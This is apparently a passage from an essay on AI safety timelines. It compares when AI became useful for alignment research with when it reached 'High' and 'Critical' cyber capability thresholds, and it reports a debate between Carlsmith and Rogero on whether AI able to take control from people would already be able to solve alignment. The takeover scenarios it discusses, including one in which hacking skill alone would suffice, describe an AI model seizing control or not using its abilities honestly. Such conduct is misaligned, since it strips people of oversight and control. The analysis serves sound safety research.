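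Dangerous skills have advanced over the same months. According to its system card, GPT-5.3-Codex, launched in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cyber capability under its safety framework, which it did as a precaution. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the next level, "Critical".

Companies set thresholds to trigger stronger precautions, which can raise the top of the band, so AI that crosses a threshold hasn't necessarily reached the top. But crossing one weakens the hope that help with alignment will arrive well before any serious danger. In 2026, AI became useful for measurable alignment work at about the same time as it became dangerous at hacking, while its judgement about what research to do was still worse than experienced people's.

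Carlsmith expects that any AI able to take control from people could also do alignment research at the level of top human experts, partly because it would eventually have to align its own successors. If so, AI will have that ability for at least some time before a loss of control, and the hard part will be getting it to use the ability honestly. Rogero worries instead that an AI able to solve alignment could probably already take over. The 2026 results can't settle this dispute, because fixing known faults in small models is far short of solving alignment.

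Carlsmith's expectation is most plausible if a takeover needs broad planning and research skill. If hacking alone were enough, a narrow acceleration could close the window while AI still depended on people to decide which alignment experiments were worth running. AI would have provided plenty of labour for experiments but little help with the conceptual work, so people would have had to do most of that work in the calendar time available.
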